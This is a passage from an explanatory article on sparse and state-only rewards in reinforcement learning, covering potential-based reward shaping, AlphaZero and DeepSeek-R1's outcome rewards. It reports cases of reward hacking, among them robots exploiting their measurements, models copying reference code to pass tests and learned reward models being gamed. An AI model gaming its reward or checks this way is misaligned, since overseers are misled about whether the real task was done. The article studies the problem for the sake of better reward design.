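# Sparse, state-only rewards in reinforcement learning: the cost in learning speed and the protection against proxies

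## What sparse and state-only rewards are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Whoever sets up the training decides what earns reward. A sparse reward is zero on almost every step the program takes early in training and non-zero only when a specified result occurs, such as a robot's hand reaching a target. A state-only reward depends on the state of the world and not directly on which action the program took. A reward with both properties specifies a result but not how to achieve it. Learning is usually slow because the program gets no feedback until it first produces the result.

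### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The move from s to s′ is called a transition. It can involve chance, so it has a probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. Many tasks run in episodes, which are separate attempts that each start afresh.

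The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return.

A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. Q(s, a) is the expected return from first taking action a in s and following π after that, so it equals the average of r + γV(s′) over the possible next states s′. An optimal policy has the highest V in every state, and an agent that knows the optimal Q can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q in each state. Many algorithms estimate these values from experience. In the simplest, the effect of a reward spreads backwards one step at a time, because a state's estimate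 can improve only after its successor's has.

The agent starts without knowing P or the reward function and learns about both only by acting. It therefore has to explore, trying actions that do not look best on its current estimates. A crude but common method is to act at random on a small fraction of steps. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of steps or episodes it needs to reach a stated level of performance. It can differ greatly between two reward functions that have exactly the same optimal policy.

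### A chain of cells

A toy problem illustrates these quantities. The agent starts in cell 1 of a row of cells numbered 1 to n. Its two actions are "advance", which moves it forward one cell, and "return", which sends it back to cell 1. Reaching cell n gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0.

The optimal policy is to advance every time. With ten cells and γ = 0.9, advancing from cell 1 is worth 0.9⁸, about 0.43, while pressing "return" there wastes a step and is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Without discounting (γ = 1), the two actions would tie, because an agent that takes a thousand extra steps before walking to the end collects the same reward of 1 as an agent that goes straight there. A designer who wants speed without discounting can add the same small penalty to every step, whatever the action.

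Anyone who can see the chain can solve it easily. An agent that starts with random choices receives only zero rewards until it happens to advance n − 1 times in a row, which takes a very long time on a long chain.

### Three ways to write a reward

Textbooks write the reward as r(s), r(s, a) or r(s, a, s′), and the choice affects what a designer can express. With r(s), the designer can reward a state, such as the gripper being at the target or the box being on the shelf. With r(s, a), the designer can also penalize effort or forbid a particular action. The third form also includes the next state, so it can reward a change, such as the gripper moving closer to the target.

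A state-only reward r(s) cannot distinguish between two actions with the same consequences. If a gentle push and a violent one leave the box in the same place, and the state holds no trace of the difference, both pushes receive the same reward. Adding action terms to the reward removes this limit entirely. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short proof that starts with any list of approved actions, at least one for each state. If the reward is 0 for an approved action and −1 for any other, the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose actions from the list. However, a designer who can fill in the whole list has already solved the task.

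Some tasks can't be expressed in any of the three forms, such as "always go in the same direction" on a grid. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal in every cell, and so is any zigzag that mixes them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such tasks exist for three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. Their theorem covers every reward that depends only on the current step.

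These forms are less distinct than the notation suggests. A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can turn r(s, a, s′) into r(s, a) by averaging over the next states, without changing any policy's expected return. In an exercise from aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, a problem set for a standard textbook, students convert r(s, a) into r(s) with matching optimal policies. The conversion adds a state after each choice to record the action taken, gives the reward there, and adjusts the discount because there are now twice as many steps. Even a penalty for effort can then be written as a function of the state. So "state-only" is a meaningful restriction only relative to a particular description of the world, and only if that description doesn't record the agent's own actions.

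The term "state-only" is ambiguous in a second way. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it for a function of the current state alone. In the wider sense, it covers any reward without an action term, including r(s′) and r(s, s′). The difference matters on the chain, where the cells before and after a step reveal which action the agent took, so r(s, s′) can express everything that r(s, a) can.

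The strict sense matters for a theorem by Fu and colleagues, who studied programs that infer a reward from demonstrations. They wanted rewards that would still produce the right behavior after the environment's transitions changed. They proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, an inferred reward that preserves the optimal policies under every possible set of transitions must also depend only on the state. In the chain, for example, suppose the agent acts by pressing one of two buttons, and someone swaps the wiring. A reward for pressing the left button, which used to mean "advance", would now reward going back to the start, while a reward for arriving in cell n would still be correct.

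### Density and action terms are separate choices

The opposite of a sparse reward is a dense one, which gives informative, varying feedback on most steps. A reward can be dense without prescribing behavior, as robot reaching shows, although people often assume that a reward for the result alone must be sparse.

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced FetchReach, a simulated task in which a seven-jointed arm must bring its gripper to a target point. The current documentation, Farama's *Reach*, describes two versions of the task. The sparse version gives a reward of 0 when the gripper is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The dense version gives minus the distance to the target on every step. Neither reward includes a term for the agent's actions. Farama's *Reacher* describes a simpler two-jointed arm whose reward is minus the distance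 to the target, minus 0.1 times the squared torque. The remaining combination, a sparse reward with an action term, is easy to build by adding a similar penalty to the sparse FetchReach reward.

| | State-only | With an action term |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 within 5 cm of the target, −1 otherwise | 0 within 5 cm of the target, −1 otherwise; minus 0.1 × the squared size of the action on every step |
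| Dense | Minus the distance to the target | Minus the distance to the target, minus 0.1 × the squared torque |

Distance to the goal is therefore both dense and state-only. A designer can use it to guide the arm at every step without specifying how the arm should move. A designer can also penalize effort without rewarding progress. The size of the action term is a separate choice. With Reacher's default weights, running both motors at full torque incurs a penalty of 0.2 per step, the same as being 20 cm from the target.

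When a sparse reward has an action term, only the goal part is sparse. In Farama's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a well-known example, the agent receives 100 for driving a car to the top of a hill and loses 0.1 times the square of its throttle on every step. An agent that has never reached the top therefore still receives feedback, but only about its throttle use.

The FetchReach reward uses −1 where the definition calls for zero, but the difference is harmless because every episode lasts 50 steps by default, whether or not the gripper arrives. Adding 1 to each reward therefore raises every return by the same amount and gives the familiar 1 for success and 0 for failure. This shift would not be harmless if the episode ended at the goal. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards* (Vasan et al., 2024) studies such minimum-time tasks, which give −1 on every step until the agent arrives, and counts them as sparse.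 Adding 1 to each of those rewards would give every policy a return of zero, because the −1 penalty is the only incentive to reach the goal. These tasks still resemble other sparse-reward tasks because a new agent gets the same reward on every step until its first success.

How sparse a reward is also depends on how often the untrained policy reaches the goal. The same reward formula can be nearly dense on a chain of three cells and hopelessly sparse on a chain of fifty. FetchReach draws its targets from a cube 30 cm on a side around the gripper's starting point, so an arm that never moves succeeds about 2% of the time. Plappert and colleagues warn that the task is easy enough for partly broken programs to learn. Vasan and colleagues found that the untrained policy's rate of hitting the goal is a robust early indicator of whether learning will succeed.

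The term "sparse" can be confusing because it also describes rewards that are rare in time but graded. The documentation page *Mujoco* lists an arm-reaching task called ReacherSparse, which penalizes distance only on the last of its 200 steps. A miss by 3 cm scores better than a miss by 30 cm, so even an untrained agent gets useful information at the end of each attempt. For a box-pushing task, the same page distinguishes "temporally sparse" rewards, which arrive only at the end, from "spatially sparse" ones, which require the box to be almost in place. Spatially sparse rewards give an untrained agent little information because it rarely gets the box that close.

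### Shaping, proxies and reward hacking

Abel and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, point out that reward both defines the task and provides "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it efficiently. A sparse reward defines the task but gives the agent little help in learning it. Reward shaping adds extra reward to the task reward to speed up learning. The term "shaping" comes from animal training. B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck a spot by feeding them first for turning toward it, then for moving closer, and finally only for touching it.

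Rewarding intermediate progress can change the optimal policy. Suppose the designer of a ten-cell chain gives a reward of k/10 for every arrival in cell k, so that rewards increase along the chain and the last cell still gives 1. An agent in cell 9 can either finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or press "return" and walk up to cell 9 again, forever. At γ = 0.9 the endless loop is worth about 4.3, so the optimal policy never reaches the last cell. A reward of minus the distance to the end would have been safe here, because reaching the end stops the negative rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policies unchanged in any such environment. It is built from a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising the state is.

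A reward for progress is a proxy, a quantity that someone rewards or pursues in place of what the designer wants. Reward hacking is raising the reward while failing at, or harming, what the designer wanted. It also happens outside toy problems. In an experiment published in 2004, researchers trained a Lego robot to follow a marked path by rewarding it for staying on the path. Its actions were forward, left and right, so they expected it to drive forward. Instead, it learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating its moves, and it covered the first straight stretch over and over. To correct this, the researchers added an action term, an extra reward for moving forward.

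A trained agent can also pursue a proxy when the reward contains none. Suppose a red disc marks the target in every training episode of a reaching task. A policy that steers toward the target and one that steers toward red things earn identical rewards, so the reward gives no basis for selecting the first. If there is later a red cup on the table, the second policy reaches for the cup. The reward earned distinguishes this failure from one caused by a proxy in the reward. The looping agent on the chain scores very well under a faulty formula, while the arm that reaches for the cup scores badly under a correct one.

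### The state of the world and its measurement

All of these definitions treat the reward as a function of the state s. This holds in a simulated task such as FetchReach, where the program reads the gripper's exact coordinates and computes the distance without error. Nobody can read the exact state of a physical arm, so the reward there is a function of a measurement m(s), such as a camera image, a joint sensor reading or a human judge's verdict on a video.

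The difference between the state and its measurement matters when the measurement stops being accurate, and an agent can cause this because the measuring equipment is part of the world it acts on. In 2017 OpenAI described a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. A reward for having the object in the gripper would have been state-only and, for an untrained robot, sparse. The robot was instead rewarded when the object appeared, from one angle, to be in the gripper.

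The reward also need not be computed from what the agent observes. A policy may act on camera pixels while the training program scores it on exact coordinates, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the camera.

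## The case for rewarding only the result

One response to slow learning is to accept it. On this view, the reward should only define the task, and any help with learning should come from elsewhere. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the best-known version in their reinforcement learning textbook, where they write that designers should use the reward to tell the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved".

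In their chess example, the agent should receive +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. It should get nothing for taking pieces or controlling the center, because it might find a way to do those things without winning. In a footnote, they add that a designer who knows something about good play should put that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value function.

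Sutton and Barto also accept dense rewards. In the same chapter, they mention rewarding a walking robot for its forward motion on every step and penalizing a robot arm for jerky movement. Both fit their rule if the designer wants forward motion and smoothness for their own sake. In chess, their advice leads to a sparse reward because the designer wants only a win, which comes at the end of the game.

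### The vacuum cleaner

A similar rule appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard textbook on the field. Russell and Norvig (1995) warn designers that "you often get what you ask for". If an agent is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, which a reader summarizes in *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, the vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt and cleans it up again, over and over. Russell and Norvig's general rule is to base the measure on what one wants in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave.

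Suppose a room contains 20 units of dirt, and the machine can pick up or dump one unit per step. If it earns one point per unit collected, cleaning the room once earns 20 points, but alternately dumping and collecting dirt for 1,000 steps earns about 500. If it instead loses one point per step for each unit of dirt on the floor, dumping only lowers its score.

That second reward is state-only, but it is also dense. Russell and Norvig's rule therefore supports judging states rather than behavior, but it is not an argument against frequent feedback. Brain Dump's *Rational Agent*, another set of notes on the book, adds that the rule refers to states of the environment. An agent that graded itself on its own picture of the world could delude itself into thinking it was perfect.

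### Why extra terms carry a risk

Let U be the designer's measure of the agent's performance, and R the reward the agent receives in training. If R = U, any policy that earns more reward also scores higher on U, however hard the agent optimizes. Suppose the designer instead sets R = U + wF, where F counts some subgoal and w is its weight. The agent can then earn more reward by lowering U whenever doing so raises wF by more than U falls. A weak learner may never find such a trade, but a stronger one is more likely to.

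The weight w is an exchange rate between the proxy and the result. Suppose a chess agent gets an extra 0.1 for each piece it captures. It can checkmate now for a reward of 1, or first capture the opponent's five remaining pieces and then try for checkmate. If the delayed attempt wins with probability p and otherwise ends in a draw, the second plan is worth 0.5 + p without discounting, so the agent will risk a certain win whenever p is above 0.5. At 0.01 per capture, it will do so only when p is above 0.95. The designer has to guess a rate, even though captures have no value of their own under the rules of chess.

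A reward for the result alone also leaves the agent free to use methods its designer never thought of. This helps only if the reward is right. The Lego robot had a flawed reward, and the unforeseen method it found was to zigzag backwards along its path.

The equality R = U is a strong condition, but it protects the designer only in the situations that occur during training. The arm that learned to reach for red things did so even though its reward was correct throughout training.

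### Chess from results alone

DeepMind's game-playing programs follow the chess advice closely. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with only wins and losses as its reward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues generalized it into AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaZero knew the rules and started from random play. Its only reward was the final result of each game, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

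Its main chess opponent was Stockfish, a traditional champion program. Stockfish scored a position with a weighted sum of hand-made features, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, pawn structure and king safety. These features resemble the subgoals that Sutton and Barto would keep out of the reward, though Stockfish used them to guide its search and not as a reward.

AlphaZero has to learn its own way of judging positions. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the final score (v). A search guided by both outputs chooses the moves in each training game. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

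(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls v toward the actual result. The second pulls p toward π, the move probabilities the search produced, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small. One result at the end of a game can thus correct the value estimate of any position in it. The agent ends up with detailed guidance on every move, which it has learned from results.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It beat Elmo, a champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, notes that all earlier strong chess and shogi programs relied on game-specific heuristics.

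These matches show that a reward for the result alone can be enough. They don't show that it works better than a reward with extra terms, because no opponent was a version of AlphaZero that was also rewarded for captures. The evidence that it leads to unforeseen methods is also mixed. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself, which is impressive, but chess players already knew those openings.

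### DeepSeek's choice for language models

The same choice arises in training language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An outcome reward gives one score to a whole attempt at a problem, and a process reward scores each intermediate step. The state here is the text so far, which includes every action the model has taken, so distinguishing state-only rewards from rewards with action terms is of little use. It matters more whether the reward depends only on the answer or also on the reasoning.

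DeepSeek chose outcome rewards for the reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on problems with checkable answers. One reward came from a program that checked the model's final answer to a math problem against the known solution, or ran its code on test cases. A second, equally weighted reward was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

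DeepSeek was motivated partly by the hope that the model would find unforeseen methods. It hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. For reasoning tasks, it also avoided neural reward models, which are networks trained to predict a score. It had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the process.

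*DeepSeek-R1* lists three objections to process rewards. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Finally, a learned model that scores the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". DeepSeek adds that such models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and that its own failure with them doesn't prove they can't work.

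The direct evidence for the third objection is weaker than the word "inevitably" suggests. In DeepSeek's documented case of hacking, a model scored whole answers for helpfulness, and this reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This counts against learned rewards in general, including learned outcome rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a case closer to the objection. It trained a model to write critiques and rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

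DeepSeek added other rewards to the outcome rewards when it trained the final R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left math scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. DeepSeek also used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because training on them for longer risked reward hacking.

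### Practice in 2026

Outcome rewards remain in use wherever a program can check the answer. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and describes it as giving a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later DeepSeek model, still recommends simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

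For the other tasks, DeepSeek has dropped conventional reward models, which output a single score. The language model now grades attempts itself using rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves its grading too. DeepSeek also applies length penalties, which differ between the model's reasoning modes. With these penalties, the reward depends on effort as well as the result.

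Other developers are moving in a similar direction. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity and coherence. All four models come from Chinese companies, and according to the survey, developers often document these practices only partially. On this evidence, the case for outcome rewards has held up in math and code, while developers rely on graded judgments for writing and conversation.

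### What the view concedes and assumes

Rewarding only the result can take a lot of computation. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate games, and *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts the number of games in the millions. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. Training takes even longer when each result is slow to check. DeepSeek made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better than its predecessor at that work.

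Rewarding only the result also requires the designer to be able to measure it. Russell and Norvig concede in their footnote that judging how clean a floor is takes more than weighing the dirt. DeepSeek reports that it could not build a reliable reward for writing. Even an automatic test can reward the wrong behavior, as when the models in *Kevin* (2025) earned reward for new graphics-processor code by copying the reference implementation.

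The other assumption is that the learner sometimes succeeds. Self-play helps with this in chess, because a beginner faces an equally weak opponent and every decisive game has a winner. A language model with a hard math problem has no such help. For each question, R1-Zero made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

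The algorithm makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the reward depends only on correctness, one right answer among 16 gets an A of about 3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the algorithm learns nothing from them. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%.

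The starting model therefore matters a great deal. DeepSeek notes that its base model had seen a large amount of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Size was not the only factor, though, since Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after similar training, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. In these cases, much of the designer's help came through the initial policy, which is one of the places where Sutton and Barto recommend providing it.

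## Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

When no capable starting policy is available, a designer who has some idea of which states are promising may want to put that idea into the reward. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to do this without changing which policies are optimal. They also explained why some earlier attempts at shaping had gone wrong, including one in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle.

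### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because an agent that keeps falling over almost never reaches the goal by chance, they rewarded it for driving toward the goal, but they did not penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

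The ten-cell chain with a reward for every arrival had the same flaw. In both cases, the agent earns reward each time it makes progress and loses none when it undoes that progress.

### The theorem and its proof

The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. The designer gives each state a potential Φ and adds the following to the task reward on every step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that adding F then does not change the optimal policies in any environment, even if the designer chose Φ badly.

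The proof only requires adding up the extra reward along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect this number because it depends only on the starting state.

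Every policy's value in a state s therefore falls by exactly Φ(s), and so does the Q-value of every action there. Subtracting the same number from all these values can't change which policy or action is best. It also preserves the gaps between them, so a policy 0.02 short of the optimum stays 0.02 short.

A loop between two cells shows the effect. Suppose cell A is next to cell B, and B is next to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A naive bonus adds 1 for every step toward the goal and nothing for a step back. Potential-based shaping uses Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(goal) = 0, so moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 and moving back adds 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. An agent that starts in A can expect these returns:

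| Reward | Move between A and B forever | Go to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 2.7 |
| With the naive bonus | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| With potential-based shaping | −1 | 1.7 |

The naive bonus gives the loop a higher return than the goal. Potential-based shaping lowers both returns by Φ(A) = 1, so the goal's return stays 2.7 higher than the loop's.

Without the γ in the formula, the added reward would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent would make a small net gain each time it went from A to B and back. It would gain 1 by moving to B and lose 1 by moving back, but the loss would come a step later and count for only 0.9.

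Potential-based shaping also removes the exchange-rate problem from the chess example, in which an agent with a bonus of 0.1 per capture risked a certain win to take five more pieces. Suppose the designer sets Φ to 0.1 times the number of pieces captured so far, with no discounting. The five captures still add 0.5 to the reward when they happen, but Φ returns to zero when the game ends, so the agent loses that 0.5 on the last move. Checkmating immediately is therefore better than taking the pieces first whenever the delay risks the win. This is true for any size of bonus per capture.

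Because F varies from step to step, adding it to a sparse reward makes the reward dense. F depends only on the states before and after the step, not on the action, so it is state-only in the wider sense, but not in the strict sense that Fu and colleagues needed for environments whose transitions change.

### The converse and its limits

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If F is not potential-based, there is an environment in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only safe way to add reward when the designer knows nothing about the environment.

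The converse allows other kinds of shaping to be harmless in some environments. On the ten-cell chain, a penalty of 0.1 for pressing "return" isn't derived from a potential, but it is harmless because advancing was already the best choice and the designer knew which button moved the agent forward. If the buttons' effects were swapped, so that "return" moved the agent forward, walking to the end from cell 1 would incur discounted penalties of about 0.61 for a reward worth 0.43, and the best policy would be to stay in cell 1.

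According to the paper's abstract, other transformations may fail "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call the result a partial converse because it relies on an assumption about the transitions, and they mention a similar result under weaker assumptions. They also trace the positive half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975.

The converse also concerns only rewards that a designer adds to the original. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policies either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

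### Potentials as initial estimates

Sutton and Barto's advice was to put knowledge about good play into the initial value function and leave the reward alone. For a simple learner, potential-based shaping amounts to the same thing, as Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He considered Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after each step:

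Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Suppose one agent receives shaping and starts from a table Q₀, while another receives only the task reward and starts from Q₀ + Φ. When the unshaped agent makes a correction, the potentials in its table contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the bracket. The shaped agent receives the same amount as extra reward, so given the same experiences, the two agents make identical corrections and their tables always differ by Φ(s).

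That difference is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values behaves the same way in both cases, even when it uses the usual methods of mixing in random actions. Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent uses a table should initialize it with the potentials instead of using shaping. A neural network's initial output is harder to set for every state, so shaping can be a more practical way to supply the same knowledge.

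The equivalence narrows the disagreement with Sutton and Barto. Their objection applies to bonuses that change the task, and potential-based shaping works like initial guesses that experience later corrects.

### The ideal potential

The best initial guess for a state is its true value under an optimal policy, V*(s). In the ten-cell chain with γ = 0.9, V* is 1 in cell 9, 0.9 in cell 8, and so on down to 0.43 in cell 1. If the designer uses these values as the potential, every correct step gives a shaped reward of exactly 0, while pressing "return" gives −0.04 in cell 1 and −0.61 in cell 9. The agent can then tell the two buttons apart from the reward on each step, without first reaching the end.

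*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* suggests building potentials by estimating the optimal value function, V*. One of its test problems is a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential for this grid is minus the number of cells to the goal, counted along rows and columns, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. The experiments also included half that potential.

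In another test, the agent must collect numbered flags in order. The potential function estimates the remaining travel time from the number of flags already collected. This lets a designer reward subgoals without giving the agent a reason to collect them for their own sake.

### Where an episode ends

The proof assumed that the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, but it doesn't in an episode that stops after n steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the zero-reward state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

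His solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. On its last step, the agent then loses whatever it has gained from rising potentials. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode, even if the same state has its ordinary potential in other episodes.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes asking a language model to score the agent's progress and using the score as the potential. They checked the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged on a problem with three states. Going forward twice earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while the alternative action gives a reward of −0.1 and sends the agent back to the start.

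The optimal policy stayed the same under all four potentials tested, including one with values up to 20 times the task reward. One of the four was 1 in every state, including the final state, which breaks Grześ's rule that the final state's potential must be zero. That did not change the optimal policy, but a potential of −20 in the final state would have made it better never to finish. The paper's claim that the model's scores can be arbitrarily wrong therefore holds only if the program sets the final state's potential to zero.

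### Potentials that change during training

A designer may lack a good potential at the start and want to improve it during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it. The terms then cancel as before. The equivalence with initial Q-values no longer holds, because values set at the start can't include later changes to the potential.

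One test of this result used deliberately useless potentials. The agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, every state it entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potentials were random but tended to be higher far from the goal. The potentials never stopped changing, but the agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than an agent without shaping.

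The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, but it can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-player coordination game, unshaped agents settled on the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials found it more often, simply because they explored differently.

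Many current methods adjust the extra reward throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026) surveys these methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and finds that the relationship between how fast the extra reward changes and how stably the agent learns is still unresolved.

### The same optimum, but slower learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, and an agent in training may be far from it. A poor potential can send the agent in the wrong direction for a long time. Wiewiora notes that initial values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and a potential that is too low has the same effect.

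Shaping can fail even with the ideal potential, the optimal value function V*. Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested this potential on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Correct steps had a shaped reward of 0, and all other steps had a negative shaped reward. The agent did not converge within 100,000 steps when all Q-values started at 1, or when they all started at −1.

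If the Q-values start at 1, each action looks worse than the untried ones once the agent tries it, so the agent has to work through all of them, possibly many times. If they start at −1, almost any action looks better than the untried ones, and the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Starting at 0 worked much better. The ideal starting value is slightly below 0, so that a correct action looks better than an untried one and a wrong action looks worse.

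Müller and Kudenko propose correcting a mismatch by adding a constant to all the potentials, which shifts the shaped reward by the same amount on every step before the last. But the potential where an episode ends must stay at zero, so the reward on the last step shifts by a different amount. This can make all endings, including the goal, look attractive or bad.

Shaping with a potential that changes smoothly can penalize slow progress. If γ is 0.99 and the current potential is 0.5, a step must raise the potential by more than about 0.005 to earn any extra reward, and a smaller increase brings a small penalty.

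### A test on two grid worlds

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reported a controlled test of how much these effects matter. They committed to their conditions, measures and main statistical tests before running the experiments. The agent starts in one corner of a small grid and has to reach the opposite corner within 324 steps. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, minus a small amount for each step.

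The agent sees only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and has no memory. It learns with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The study has 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten per condition.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the sparse reward with two potentials. Both are −1 at the start and rise to 0 at the goal. One depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and the other on the length of the shortest open path. They also tried a naive bonus, which rewards the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but never penalizes it for moving away.

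Before running anything, they worked out what shaping does to single steps. The formula splits into two parts:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

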